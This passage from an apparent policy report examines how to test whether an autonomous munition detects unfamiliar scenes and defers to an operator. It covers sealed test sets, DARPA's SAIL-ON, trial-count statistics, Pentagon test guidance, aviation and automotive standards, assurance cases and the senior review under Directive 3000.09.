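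The sealed test set also needs ordinary scenes, because otherwise a munition that always defers would get a perfect score. It should include scenes that are new but easy, such as dark vehicle hulls on snow-covered steppe, where deferring is a mistake unless the approved envelope excludes snow.

Developers need to see failures in order to fix them, but once they have seen a test scene, it becomes a training scene and no longer shows how the munition handles unfamiliar situations. One compromise is to release half of the scenes and keep the rest sealed. Suppose the munition handled 60 percent of both halves correctly, and after a round of fixes it handles 95 percent of the released half and 65 percent of the sealed half. Most of the improvement on the released half is then specific to those scenes.

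It also matters who writes the test scenes. Retired tank officers will write good scenes about tanks, but someone who has worked on a farm is more likely to think of the unloading pipe on a harvester.

### DARPA's SAIL-ON program

In February 2019, DARPA announced Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a program built around hidden novelties (DARPA, 2019). The agency observed that AI systems cope badly with an adversary's surprise actions, fluctuating weather and unfamiliar terrain.

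In the program, some teams created test environments, many based on games, and wrote novelties for them, such as a new kind of object or a change in gravity. Other teams built software agents without knowing which novelties were coming. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built an agent called OpenMIND, say objective evaluations of it were possible because of teams from the University of Texas at Dallas, the Australian National University, Washington State University and the US Naval Research Laboratory.

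In a typical trial, an agent played a series of games. The early games followed the rules it had trained under. At a point hidden from the agent, the novelty appeared and then stayed for the remaining games. Evaluators scored three things:

- whether the agent raised an alarm after the novelty appeared and none before it;
- how many novel games went by before the alarm;
- how well the agent then performed, compared with an ordinary agent.

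In some trials the evaluators told the agent when the novelty began, so that they could measure coping separately from detection.

Under the strict rule about early alarms, a trial fails if the detector raises an alarm before the novelty appears. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary games and a trial starts with 20 ordinary games, the chance of no early alarm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Even a detector that never missed a novelty would fail almost two-thirds of such trials. An agent can do better by waiting until several games in a row look odd before it raises an alarm. A single munition over a town can't wait for repeated signs, but a brigade that launches ten could pool their scores and notice that all ten show slight uncertainty about the same place.

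DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* reports that agents in classification tasks began with their known categories plus one for everything unknown. In the harder CONDDA exercise, which DARPA did not use in its evaluation, agents also sort the unknown items into new categories. A munition only needs to classify harvesters as unknown, without discovering that they form a category.

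The program's design is more useful here than its results. SAIL-ON shows that outside teams can write and score hidden novelties for many competing systems, but it supplies no detection rate that a program office could cite for a weapon. Teams have published papers on agents that detected and adapted to some of the novelties in these games, though program-wide scores are hard to find in public. DOT&E's *SAIL-ON*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a plan to finish by evaluating the systems in a military domain, and public scores from that stage are also hard to find.

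### Raising the difficulty in simulation

A simulator lets testers change one condition gradually and see whether errors or deferrals rise first. In the invented results below, the software becomes less accurate as snow covers more of the ground, and two detectors respond differently.

| Snow cover | Wrong reports before any deferral | Scenes deferred, detector A | Scenes deferred, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
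| 0% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 70% | 8% |
| 75% | 12% | 95% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 99% | 90% |

If users accept an error rate of 2 percent, the competence boundary lies somewhere between 25 and 50 percent snow cover. By the time snow cover passes that boundary, Detector A is already deferring on most scenes, while Detector B hardly reacts until the error rate is several times the accepted level. A test that compared only bare ground with full snow would have rated the two almost equally. Lohn argues that learned models tend to get worse gradually as inputs move away from the training data, so testers should expect gradual declines like this one rather than a sudden drop.

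Varying conditions together takes many more runs. Ten conditions with five settings each give 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly 10 million, and the Department of Defense guidebook estimates that a real autonomous system could meet billions or trillions. Testers can reduce the number of runs by choosing them so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. In this example, that takes only a few dozen runs and would include snow with a town, but testers could still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. They can also use search software that starts with a coarse sweep and then concentrates its runs where the results change fastest.

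However, the simulator contains only what people put into it. If its library of objects has no farm machinery, no number of runs will produce a harvester. Simulated pictures can also set off a detector merely because they are unusually clean, as in the Navy and Air Force radar experiments. Testers should run simulated summer scenes first. If the munition defers on those far more often than on real summer scenes, the simulator can't show whether snow makes it defer.

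### Live trials against a team playing the enemy

A munition that explodes on impact is hard to test repeatedly. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends substitute aircraft, which range from foam hobby planes to modified fighters. Testers can mount the munition's camera and software on a reusable drone with no warhead. The drone dives, pulls up at a safe height and records what it would have hit.

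A simple safety program, like those described under run-time assurance, can take control if the drone behaves dangerously, so testers can attempt riskier flights. If the fielded munition won't carry that program, testers have to count every takeover as a failure.

The team playing the enemy needs a clear aim, such as making the munition attack a tractor, hiding a tank from it, or overwhelming the operator with queries, because different aims expose different weaknesses. The team's knowledge also affects which methods it tries. Soldiers who have only watched the munition fly will try nets and plywood, while engineers with a copy of the software can search for a paint pattern that the detector accepts. The team also needs freedom to improvise, since a fully scripted trial would not have revealed the trouble Patriot crews had with unscripted events.

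If the team fools the munition, the trial has proved a weakness. If the team fails, that is only limited evidence that the munition is hard to fool, and the guidebook warns that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. Testers can make a negative result more informative by recording how long the team tried and what access it had. Three weeks of failed attempts with a copy of the software are much stronger evidence than an afternoon of them.

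### From the alarm to the operator's decision

When a weapon depends on a person to resolve its doubts, its detection rate is only the first link in a chain. Suppose the munition raises an alarm in 90 percent of the scenes where it should. The message gets through 90 percent of the time, the operator notices 95 percent of messages, decides correctly in 80 percent of those cases, and gets the answer back in time in 90 percent. If each figure was measured on the cases that survived the previous step, the chance that the whole sequence works is:

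0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 55 percent

Although no single figure looks alarming, the munition gets the right answer in time in only a little over half of the sequences. Some of the failures are harmless, because a munition that aborts when nobody replies won't hit the harvester. Testers should therefore record how each sequence ends as well as whether it worked.

Trials of this kind have to reproduce the boredom of a real shift, because operators stay unusually alert if every second scene contains a surprise. The trials should include long quiet stretches, false alarms at the detector's actual rate, and a few unannounced surprises. In some runs, the munition should raise no alarm over the harvester, to test whether anyone catches the mistake without help.

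Recording the software's internal activity, which the Department of Defense guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation, can show why the munition deferred. If it deferred over the snowy yard because of a smudge on the lens, it got the right result by luck and would probably attack on the next pass if the lens were clean.

For a system with a supervising operator, the guidebook advises testers to assess whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether those people respond effectively. For a system with no operator in the loop, its advice centers on reliable operation, accurate decisions and staying within the commander's intent. It doesn't mention detecting anomalies there, although a munition without an operator has nobody else to notice them. Testers could fill this gap by scoring whether such a munition aborts when it should.

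### What Pentagon test guidance asks for

The most important text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the department's operational test office issued under the broader *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, and appears to be still in force. The military services and other parts of the department must follow its procedures, though the office's director can approve exceptions for programs the office oversees. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It therefore covers the munition's recognition software but not a language model that proposes where to send the munition.

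The manual comes close to requiring sealed scenarios. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never receive. The set must include out-of-distribution samples and should grow more comprehensive over time. But the stated purpose of those samples is to demonstrate "robustness to diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions", and a munition does well on that measure by labeling the snowy harvester correctly. The provision does not require testers to record whether the munition's uncertainty rose when it got the label wrong. Recording this would take little extra work, because testers could use the same pictures and add one column to the results.

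The Department of Defense manual gives conflicting guidance on testing a system outside its operating envelope. Test plans must account for surroundings that could push a system beyond its expected parameters, but testers are to do this by choosing cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". Read strictly, that would rule out snow tests for a munition approved for summer. Elsewhere, the manual has testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected envelope, which they can hardly do without testing it outside that envelope.

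The manual also suggests checking whether the test data include the combinations of features that occur in the field. This check would reveal that a dataset has snow and towns but no snowy towns. The manual gives this criterion only as an example, so a test agency may choose another.

Two provisions cover run-time monitors. Testers must support the monitoring of fielded systems, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and must enable timely detection of data drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives. Alerts are an example rather than a requirement. Drift detection can reveal that snow has changed a brigade's images since November, but it may come too late for the first munition used over a snowy town.

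The manual's treatment of the Pentagon's AI principles gives a test agency a better basis for examining a system's self-assessment. Evaluations of operational effectiveness and suitability must draw on all five principles, including the Governable principle, so a tester could reasonably ask a program office to show that its AI can detect unintended consequences.

The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems comes from the developmental test office, which deals with earlier trials. The guidebook "is not a directive", so a program can ignore its advice on adversaries, boundary searches and run-time assurance. For AI models, it refers readers to a companion volume from the same office, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

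Under the manual, the chief digital and AI office sets policy on how programs define testable AI requirements and issues guidance on test methods. Test strategies must document alignment with the AI principles, but the methods for testing that alignment are mostly advice, and the manual refers readers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for specifics. Updating that advice requires staff, and Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February.

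It is also hard for outsiders to check how test agencies apply these texts. The operational test office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

### A test plan for the munition

Suppose the army wants approval to use the munition in open country from April to October. The plan below tests how well the munition works in those conditions and what it does outside them.

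| Stage | What the testers do | Who knows the scenes beforehand | Result that sends the munition back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Withheld conditions | Have the developers retrain without snow, then without netting, then without pictures from a fogged lens | Developers and testers | It makes many mistakes in a withheld condition and rarely defers |
| 2. Simulation | Increase snow cover and reduce the distance to buildings, separately and together | Testers | Errors pass the limit before deferrals rise |
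| 3. Sealed pictures | Photograph winter villages, farmyards and ordinary summer fields from the air | The independent team | It reports machinery as armor without deferring, or defers on most summer tanks |
| 4. Live flights | Fly the software on a reusable drone over a training village | The enemy team | A cheap disguise works repeatedly |
| 5. Operator trials | Run full shifts with rare surprises and broken links | The trial's controllers | Operators approve attacks on machinery, or the munition attacks while waiting |

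The cheap stages come first because the developers are likely to change the software after each failure. They freeze it before stage 3. If they retrain the system after that, the testers need fresh sealed pictures and have to repeat at least a sample of the later stages. The program office should write down its pass marks before anyone opens the sealed set, since almost any result can look acceptable to people who have already seen it.

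Every stage includes real tanks in approved conditions, so the testers can see how often caution stops the munition from attacking valid targets. They also log the date, the position and the detector's score for each decision, which they need to tell whether a munition stopped because the scene was unfamiliar or because it had reached the edge of its approved area.

If the munition fails only the farmyard tests, the developers can add machinery to the training pictures, but the testers will then need a different unfamiliar object for the next sealed set. Alternatively, the army can widen the required distance from farms, or allow launches near them only while an operator has live video. Widening the distance is the quickest option and doesn't depend on the detector.

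### Staged and unstaged surprises

Critics can object that these tests don't show how the munition will handle situations that nobody has imagined. A statistician can generalize from a sample to a population if she knows how she drew the sample, but nobody can draw a random sample of unimagined situations. The munition could handle 200 sealed scenes correctly and fail on the next one in the field, and the theorems on novelty detection rule out a detector that works in every situation.

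Passing the test could even lead to more wrong attacks by changing how people use the weapon. Suppose 5 in every 100 launches end up outside the envelope and the munition makes a wrong attack in 30 percent of those, or 1.5 wrong attacks per 100 launches. A detector that stops 60 percent of them reduces the figure to 0.6. But if commanders hear that the munition "passed its unfamiliar-situation tests" and let 15 in every 100 launches go outside the envelope, the figure rises to 1.8, which is higher than the original 1.5 without a detector.

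The objection is correct about what a pass can prove, but a failure is informative however the scenes were sampled. If the munition attacks a harvester in a sealed scene, it has a fault that somebody can fix or plan around. Testers can also check how far their results generalize by having several teams write scenes independently. If the munition catches 80, 77 and 82 percent of its mistakes on three teams' scenes, there is some reason to expect a similar figure from a fourth. If it catches 95, 60 and 30 percent, nobody should predict anything from the average. Even close agreement is limited evidence, because the teams may share a blind spot and an enemy will look for it.

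Passing the test should support using the system inside its approved envelope, but should never justify widening that envelope. The detector is then a backup for launches that go wrong. Widening the envelope to include snow should require the usual evidence that the system is accurate in snow.

Failing to catch an unfamiliar situation has worse consequences when many weapons share the same software. Lohn observes that differences among human operators give some protection against the same failure occurring across a whole fleet. A thousand munitions with identical software, however, would all mistake the same harvester for a tank. An army can limit the damage by fielding a small batch first and studying its flights before issuing the rest.

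The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and recommends continued monitoring and testing in the field. Schiff's HALO bill in the U.S. Senate would legally require such monitoring "to the greatest extent possible", so that the department notices when a changed environment calls for new tests. The munition would have to transmit its last pictures and scores before impact, so that people can check what it hit and add unexpected cases to the next sealed set. But a munition that has to decide alone because it has lost its link can't send this data.

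## How many trials are needed, and what counts as passing

Once an independent team has sealed its test scenes, the program office must decide how many to use in testing the munition and how many errors to allow.

### Trials without a miss

Suppose the munition misses a share *p* of unfamiliar scenes, meaning that it treats them as familiar. If the scenes are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A munition with a miss rate of 1 percent has a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 scenes and a 37 percent chance of getting through 100, so a clean record that short proves little. The chance drops below 5 percent at 299 scenes. Testers who see no miss in 299 scenes can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent. In general:

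*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The shortcut 3/*p* works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The 95 percent describes the test, not the weapon, and means that a munition that misses 1 percent of the time or more would pass at most one such test in 20.

| Miss rate to rule out | Scenes needed with no miss | Scenes needed if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
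| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A munition that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail the test. Even one with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of at least one miss in 299 scenes. After a failure, developers will want to fix something and try again. If the true miss rate is 1 percent and the fixes don't lower it, each new attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 23 percent. An approving official should therefore ask how many times the developers ran the test.

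### Why pictures are not trials

The formula requires independent scenes, but pictures taken in the same condition are not independent. Suppose testers take 500 pictures in each of ten unfamiliar conditions, and the munition defers on all 5,000. Counted as 5,000 trials, this result would put the miss rate below 0.06 percent. But if the munition defers on one picture of a snowy farmyard because the ground is white, it will probably defer on the other 499 for the same reason. The test then contains only about ten independent trials, and ten passes show only that the miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent.

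The truth usually lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

effective trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

*N* is the number of pictures, *m* is the number per condition, and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a condition, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 5,000 pictures are equivalent to about 98 independent trials and the bound is 3 percent. At 0.5, they are equivalent to 20 trials and the bound is 14 percent. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a clean record, because it contains no misses to compare. They should assume a high value unless results from earlier versions of the software, which did miss some scenes, suggest a lower one.

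What counts as a trial depends on the claim. If the army wants to know how often the munition misses snowy towns, 299 different snowy towns are enough, but the result doesn't apply to fog or fishing boats. For a claim about unfamiliar situations in general, each trial needs a different kind of surprise. Few test teams could think of 299 unrelated surprises, let alone stage them. Thirty is more realistic, but 30 passes can rule out only miss rates above about 10 percent.

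The bound also holds only if each kind of surprise is as common in the test as in the war. Suppose the munition misses 0.5 percent of surprises involving unfamiliar weather and 20 percent of those involving unfamiliar machinery. Weather is easier to stage, so machinery makes up only 2 percent of the test, and the overall miss rate is 0.9 percent. If machinery makes up half of the surprises in the war, the rate is just over 10 percent. Nobody can check the proportions beforehand, and an enemy who notices the weakness will change them. Reporting the miss rate for each kind of surprise at least lets officials recalculate the overall rate for a new front, but showing a rate below 1 percent separately for ten kinds takes nearly 3,000 scenes.

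### A pass mark with two numbers

The office has to limit both missed novelty and false deferrals, because a munition that always defers, and so never attacks, would meet the first limit, and one that never defers would meet the second. It also has to require the munition to meet both limits at the same detector threshold. Otherwise a developer could meet one at a cautious setting and the other at a loose one.

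If a detector defers at random, its two error rates add up to 100 percent at any setting, so a useful detector needs a sum well below that.

Hodge and colleagues recommend writing detection requirements as a false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They consider a low rate of missed novel inputs more important for safety than a high AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds. But they warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

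For the munition over the snowy town, which the army wants to use in open country from April to October, a requirement might read:

> The munition shall proceed without an operator's approval in less than 1 percent of scenes that are outside the approved envelope or contain a kind of object absent from the training pictures. It shall defer to the operator in no more than 10 percent of scenes that are inside the envelope and that its software labels correctly. Testers shall show with 95 percent confidence that the munition meets each limit, using one frozen version of the software and one threshold. They shall count each independently chosen scene once, however many frames the camera records.

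The figures are invented, and officials would set real ones by weighing a wrong attack against a lost target. Testing the missed-novelty limit takes 299 scenes without a miss. For the false-deferral limit, testers could use 300 ordinary scenes and accept at most 21 false deferrals, because a munition with a true rate of 10 percent would pass less than 5 percent of the time. Whenever the software defers, testers also have to record the label it would otherwise have given, or they can't tell a false deferral from a useful one.

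No image detector in the ImageNet comparison would come close to passing. The best one missed 13 percent of even the obvious novelties, so its chance of catching all 299 novel scenes is practically zero. The munition as a whole could do much better, since it can check most of the envelope's limits without the camera. Those checks would not help with an unfamiliar machine in an open field in July. The office could accept a higher miss rate for such machines and state it openly, or keep the munition away from places where they work.

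### Lohn's proposal

Safety engineers already use grades called safety integrity levels to specify how often a function may fail. In the general industrial standard IEC 61508, as Lohn summarizes it, level 2 corresponds to roughly one failure in 100 uses, level 3 to one in 1,000 and level 4 to one in 10,000. The sample requirement's limit on missed novelty would therefore be at about level 2, and showing level 4 performance through a test with no failures would take about 30,000 independent scenes. Lohn concedes that treating the levels as simple failure rates oversimplifies the standards, which also prescribe how engineers must work. Some of the standards reject assigning probabilities to software errors.

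Learned software is far from what certifiers expect. In 2020 the best programs mislabeled more than one ImageNet picture in ten. Lohn calculated that a system processing ten images a second would have to be 99.999997 percent accurate to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours. Aviation accepts that failure rate only for minor functions.

Existing levels use failures per hour or per use. Lohn proposed a third kind of level for performance on out-of-distribution data, with an acceptable failure rate for each degree of unfamiliarity. Certifiers would also estimate how often a system will encounter data of each degree. The table applies Lohn's five degrees to the munition, with invented figures for 10,000 launches.

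| Degree | Example | Launches | Wrong attacks allowed | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Tanks on summer grass | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| Near-distribution | Tanks on wet autumn fields | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Somewhat out | Tanks on snow-covered steppe | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Far out | Snowy town with farm machinery | 90 | 3% | 2.7 |
| Very far out | Harbor at night through a fogged lens | 10 | 10% | 1 |

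The total is about 19 wrong attacks. If the fighting moves so that 900 of the launches are over snowy towns, and correspondingly fewer are over summer grass, the total rises to about 42, even though the munition still meets every limit in the table.

A scheme like this has an advantage over requiring detection alone, because it covers weapons that have no safe way to stop. Lohn points out that detection becomes less useful as autonomy increases. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, and a military system without communications similarly can't hand control to an operator.

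The weak point is ranking the degrees. Lohn damaged 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and tested five networks on them. All five did worse with many small covered patches, which resemble falling snow, than with one large patch covering the same area. But some networks tolerated changes in brightness well and others tolerated noise, so "somewhat out" has no fixed meaning across networks. A program office would have to define the degrees by physical conditions and measure each network against them.

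The proposal seems to have had little direct effect. In 2025 Hodge and colleagues quoted Lohn's underlying challenge as still open. That challenge is to estimate how often and how far a system will depart from its design conditions, and how it will perform there. They also still saw a need for a standard on how to measure detection. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) took a partial step by defining an aircraft component's operating conditions through its data, whereas carmakers usually start from driving scenarios. It sorts data into kinds such as nominal, edge case, outlier and novelty. Graded requirements could be based on these kinds, but the kinds are not themselves limits on failure.

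### What aviation requires of monitors

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has the most developed civil guidance on machine learning. Its second concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. In June 2026 it released a draft third version for comment (EASA, 2026), which extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The munition is in that situation once its link fails. EASA (2026) also lists a November 2025 proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI. The concept papers are guidance, and none of this applies to weapons.

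EASA separates the conditions in which the whole system operates from the operational design domain of the learned component, which can be narrower. That domain is defined by the ranges of operating parameters, their distribution, and the dependencies between them, among other things. A developer could permit snow far from buildings but forbid it near a town, which a plain list of limits can't express. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes EASA's objectives as requiring supervision of both these conditions and out-of-distribution inputs. Torens and Gupta (2025) also say that the guidance requires supervising environmental conditions during operation.

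Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built such a monitor and tested it on a drone standing in for an air taxi. The drone used a camera to look for people on the landing site, represented in the tests by puppets, and broke off the landing if it detected any. The drone could fly at up to 100 meters, but the person detector was specified only for heights of 20 to 50 meters, speeds up to 10 meters per second and camera tilts of no more than 10 degrees. The monitor checked whether the drone was within these limits and compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images. The flights indicated that such monitoring can support both performance and safety.

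A munition could use the same division, flying over a town on its way to the box while the monitor blocks any attack there. Snow would probably show up in the picture statistics, but a picture of a harvester in a summer field could have ordinary brightness and edges, so the monitor would accept it.

Civil developers also still struggle to turn operating assumptions into a checkable domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on this in EASA's framework. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA also wants quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalizes to new data. It is exploring whether run-time monitors can count as evidence of compliance, and for now it excludes learned components from the two highest of aviation's five assurance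 levels, A and B. The American regulator, the FAA, is developing its approach from individual projects. An early one was a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a more detailed standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models that learn from labeled examples before use and stay fixed afterwards, and it will go no higher than level C. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives December 31, 2026 as the target. The requirements for monitors will remain unsettled until the final text appears.

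The level limits matter for any attempt to borrow these rules. In the aviation examples Lohn collected, weapons targeting falls in levels C and D, but missile launch falls in A and B. Software that only suggests targets to a crew might fall within the limits, but the munition would probably exceed them because it selects a target and attacks it.

### What vehicle standards require

The car industry divides the problem among several standards. One of them, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. In Lohn's summary, a frequent and life-threatening hazard gets level B if a driver can easily control it and level D, the strictest, if nobody can. By that logic, a munition that loses its link should face a stricter requirement than the same munition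 under supervision. An office could lower the rating by making dangerous situations rarer, for example by keeping the munition out of snow.

But the munition can attack a harvester even when every part is working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but can't handle a situation. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and directs developers to shrink the unknown hazardous group through analysis and testing. Sealed scenes are also meant to shrink that group.

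The closest civilian counterpart to the stop-or-ask clause is UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping in cars, which took effect in January 2021. The system must recognize every situation in which it has to return control, and then ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk maneuver, typically slowing to a stop in its lane. The regulation is clearer than Directive 3000.09 about who must recognize these situations, but it relies on a safe fallback, which a munition low on fuel over a town doesn't have. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, instead requires developers to argue that their vehicle is safe, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

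### When the environment adapts

All these templates assume that nothing in the environment is studying the monitor to defeat it. As Lohn puts it, "The snow will not change the way it falls" to interfere with a model. Engineers of civilian systems can also treat sabotage as a separate problem. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard leaves information security out of scope, and ISO 21448 leaves cyberattacks to other standards. Lohn points out that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, yet people don't call cars brittle, because laws deter and punish such acts. In war, however, camouflage and decoys are lawful, and the enemy has every reason to use them.

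Supervision carries over to weapons best when it monitors things an enemy can't easily fake, such as the date, the time in flight, or the distance to a mapped town when several independent instruments confirm the position. Checks against the training distribution carry over less well because they can catch an unplanned change of weather but not a well-chosen disguise. Civil failure rates carry over worst. An airline can use last year's failure rate in fog to forecast next year's because it can expect the fog to be similar, but a munition's miss rate may change in the week after the enemy recovers an unexploded one.

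### The assurance case

Trial counts alone can't support approval, because they rely on assumptions about whether the scenes are independent, what mix of surprises will occur and how the enemy will behave. Engineers handle this with an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument from documented evidence to a claim about the system. For the munition, the main claim might be that it will rarely attack civilian machinery when the army uses it as approved. Engineers then divide this claim into smaller ones.

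| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It stays inside its box and time window | Proof of the boundary monitor, flight tests | A false navigation signal |
| It recognizes tanks in approved conditions | Error rates on new summer pictures | Pictures from only one range |
| It defers in unfamiliar scenes | Sealed scenes without a miss | Surprises unlike the sealed ones |
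| Deferring harms nobody | Trials of the abort route | No empty ground within reach |

Hodge and colleagues describe several ways novelty detection can contribute to such an argument. While developers assemble the data, a detector can check the training pictures for gaps, and the result supports or weakens the claim that they cover the approved conditions. During verification, the frequency and accuracy of the detector's responses can be one criterion for release. In use, the detector can record when the argument's assumptions no longer hold, so that people revise the argument along with the software.

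Hodge and colleagues note that a detector that is right 99 percent of the time can still leave serious hazards in the remaining 1 percent. They add that few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give its worst-case time, which is essential for a munition in its final dive. They also cite the criticism that standard argument patterns don't capture how a weakness in the learned component affects the whole system.

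An assurance case can save trials by combining safeguards. Showing that a detector misses less than 1 percent takes 299 scenes without a failure. The army could instead argue that the detector misses less than 10 percent and that an operator watching the video misses less than 10 percent of what the detector misses, which together also give a miss rate below 1 percent. Each claim takes only 29 scenes without a failure, though testers would first have to find 29 that fool the detector, and their confidence in the pair drops to about 90 percent. Testing the operator on ordinary scenes instead could easily overstate the protection. If the operator catches only half of the scenes that fool the detector, the combined miss rate could be up to 5 percent. The Patriot units that repeated one another's mistake in 2003 had several such safeguards, all open to the same error.

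A well-organized case can also persuade people of something false. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was "safe anyway". For a weapon that defers, the equivalent assumption would be that the detector will catch whatever the other evidence missed. An approving official could guard against this by giving a separate team the same test records and having it write the strongest case against fielding the munition.

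## Who approves the weapon, and when approval lapses

If the US Army writes an assurance case for the munition, the most important readers will be four senior Pentagon officials. Unless a weapon is exempt, three of them must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and upkeep, joins them before fielding. Any of the four can block the munition by withholding approval.

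### What the officials verify

A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports each review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought clearer wording, a new flowchart and this group had turned a vague process into one people could follow, without adding major new limits on the weapons. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, describes the review in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) as a "simple checklist" based on existing rules.

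The table pairs the main items on the Department of Defense checklist with evidence of self-assessment that an official could reasonably request. The directive doesn't specifically require any of the evidence in the last column.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding | Evidence an official could request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the real interface and training | Trials in which operators answer the munition's queries |
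| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps to them, or stops or asks | No separate item | A list of what the munition measures to detect a breach |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item | Error rates on farm machinery |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place | Detector scores from each flight |
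| Testing | Plans are in place | Results from realistic conditions | Sealed scenes in the plan, then the results |
| AI principles | Plans for following them | Use consistent with them | Proof that the AI can detect unintended consequences |
| The system's limitations | No separate item | Training that explains them | Known conditions in which the munition fails to defer |

Officials can best ask for a test of whether the weapon recognizes unfamiliar situations before development, when they check the test plans. The plans must meet a standard that fits the harm an unintended engagement could do, so an official could require a lower rate of missed unfamiliar situations for a munition used near towns than for one used against warships on the open sea. If the plans include sealed test scenes and a pass mark, the officials who approve fielding will see the results. Otherwise, they will have to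 order a new test of a finished weapon that the army is waiting for.

The under secretary for research also oversees research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. These thresholds could include a limit on how often a weapon fails to recognize an unfamiliar situation, but the directive gives no figures and no date for setting them.

Even the first approval comes fairly late because, as Horowitz points out, the directive doesn't regulate research, experiments or prototypes. By the time formal development begins, the developers may already have chosen a network whose features don't distinguish harvesters from tanks. The definition of fielding, however, includes placing a prototype into operational use, so the army can't avoid the later approval by calling a deployed munition an experiment.

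### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by engaging materiel targets (equipment rather than people) in sudden or very large attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets;
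- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets.

Horowitz argues that existing reviews already ensure the safety of defensive systems. His example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980 and that operators can switch to automatic mode when too many threats arrive at once. But Patriot would seem to fit the same exemption when it guards a base against missiles, and it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended target, and Patriot's crews were aiming at missiles. For a weapon like this, senior reviewers could have asked what else looks like a missile on the radar.

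Nearly all the other requirements still apply to an exempt weapon, including the stop-or-ask clause, legal review, realistic testing, retesting after changes, and monitoring for conditions that call for more tests. The exemption removes the review by senior officials outside the service buying the weapon. That service may then be the main judge of whether the weapon can detect unfamiliar scenes, unless the operational test office also oversees the program.

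Purchasing guidance must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt from the review, both before development and before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs the review. The working group can advise only when a service or agency asks it to.

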